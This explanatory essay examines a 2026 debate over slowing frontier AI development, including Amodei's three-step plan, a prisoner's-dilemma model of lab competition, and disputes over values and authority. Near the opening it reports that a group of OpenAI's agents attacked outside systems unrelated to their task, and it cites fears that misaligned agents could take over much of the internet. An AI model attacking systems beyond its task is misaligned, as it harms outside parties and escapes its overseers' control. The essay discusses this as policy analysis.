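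By September, Amodei thought the time had come to pace frontier AI development, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

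He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so he didn't see what anyone would have done with the extra time. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of Bostrom's model, he is claiming that safety work reduces the risk much faster once capable systems exist. Someone just as worried as Amodei who expects little progress from such research has no reason to want the extra year.

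His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, as some bank supervisors have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He wants to make companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training.

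### Would evaluators be enough?

Whether the first step could work by itself depends on what the companies want. The Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in that game. The table shows one company's preferences as invented scores, and its rival has the same preferences.

| | Rival keeps going | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
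| This company keeps going | 2 | 4 |
| This company slows down | 0 | 3 |

Each company scores higher by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and score 2, although each would score 3 if both slowed down. Evaluators who can only report what they see don't solve this problem, because a company that knew its rival had slowed down would still want to continue. The companies would need an agreement with penalties.

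Now suppose the company's leaders fear the technology enough that racing ahead alone is worth only 2.5 to them. If the rival slows down, they would prefer to slow down too. They still don't want to slow down alone, so each company needs to be confident that the other will slow down, and evaluators could provide that confidence.

Sam Altman's response fits the second version better, though he may only have been making a public commitment that required little of him. He promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination need government help because competition law may forbid them, while Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The pauses of 2026 were too small to show which version is correct. Two weeks without some training is a small sacrifice,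 and so is a longer pause in a few environments. Anthropic's April freeze on changes to its training environments lasted about a month, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

### Facts, values and authority in the dispute

Two questions here are factual: how soon AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whether extra time would make them safer. President Trump, who has spoken of a "hoax", seems to reject the danger. If he is right, a slowdown would give up benefits without preventing any harm. But his administration restricted two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds in June, so its officials evidently take some dangers seriously.

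Amodei's essay also shows how much these decisions depend on values. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, slower progress means some patients will die waiting. He still favours going more slowly because he thinks the reduction in risk is worth it. A patient with two years to live could accept all his forecasts and still want the companies to hurry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent evaluators but emphasised spreading AI's benefits across countries and companies. Someone who values that aim highly might worry more about who can use the technology than about when it arrives.

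Even people who want a slowdown disagree about who should have authority over it. The Indian Express reports that David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, but a company can have a selfish reason for a correct proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown can benefit the company in the lead, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed one.

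Embedded evaluators only partly answer Karpf. In Amodei's plan, they report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess how well its models are aligned. An evaluator who thought the company was moving too fast could say so, but the company would still decide whether to slow down.
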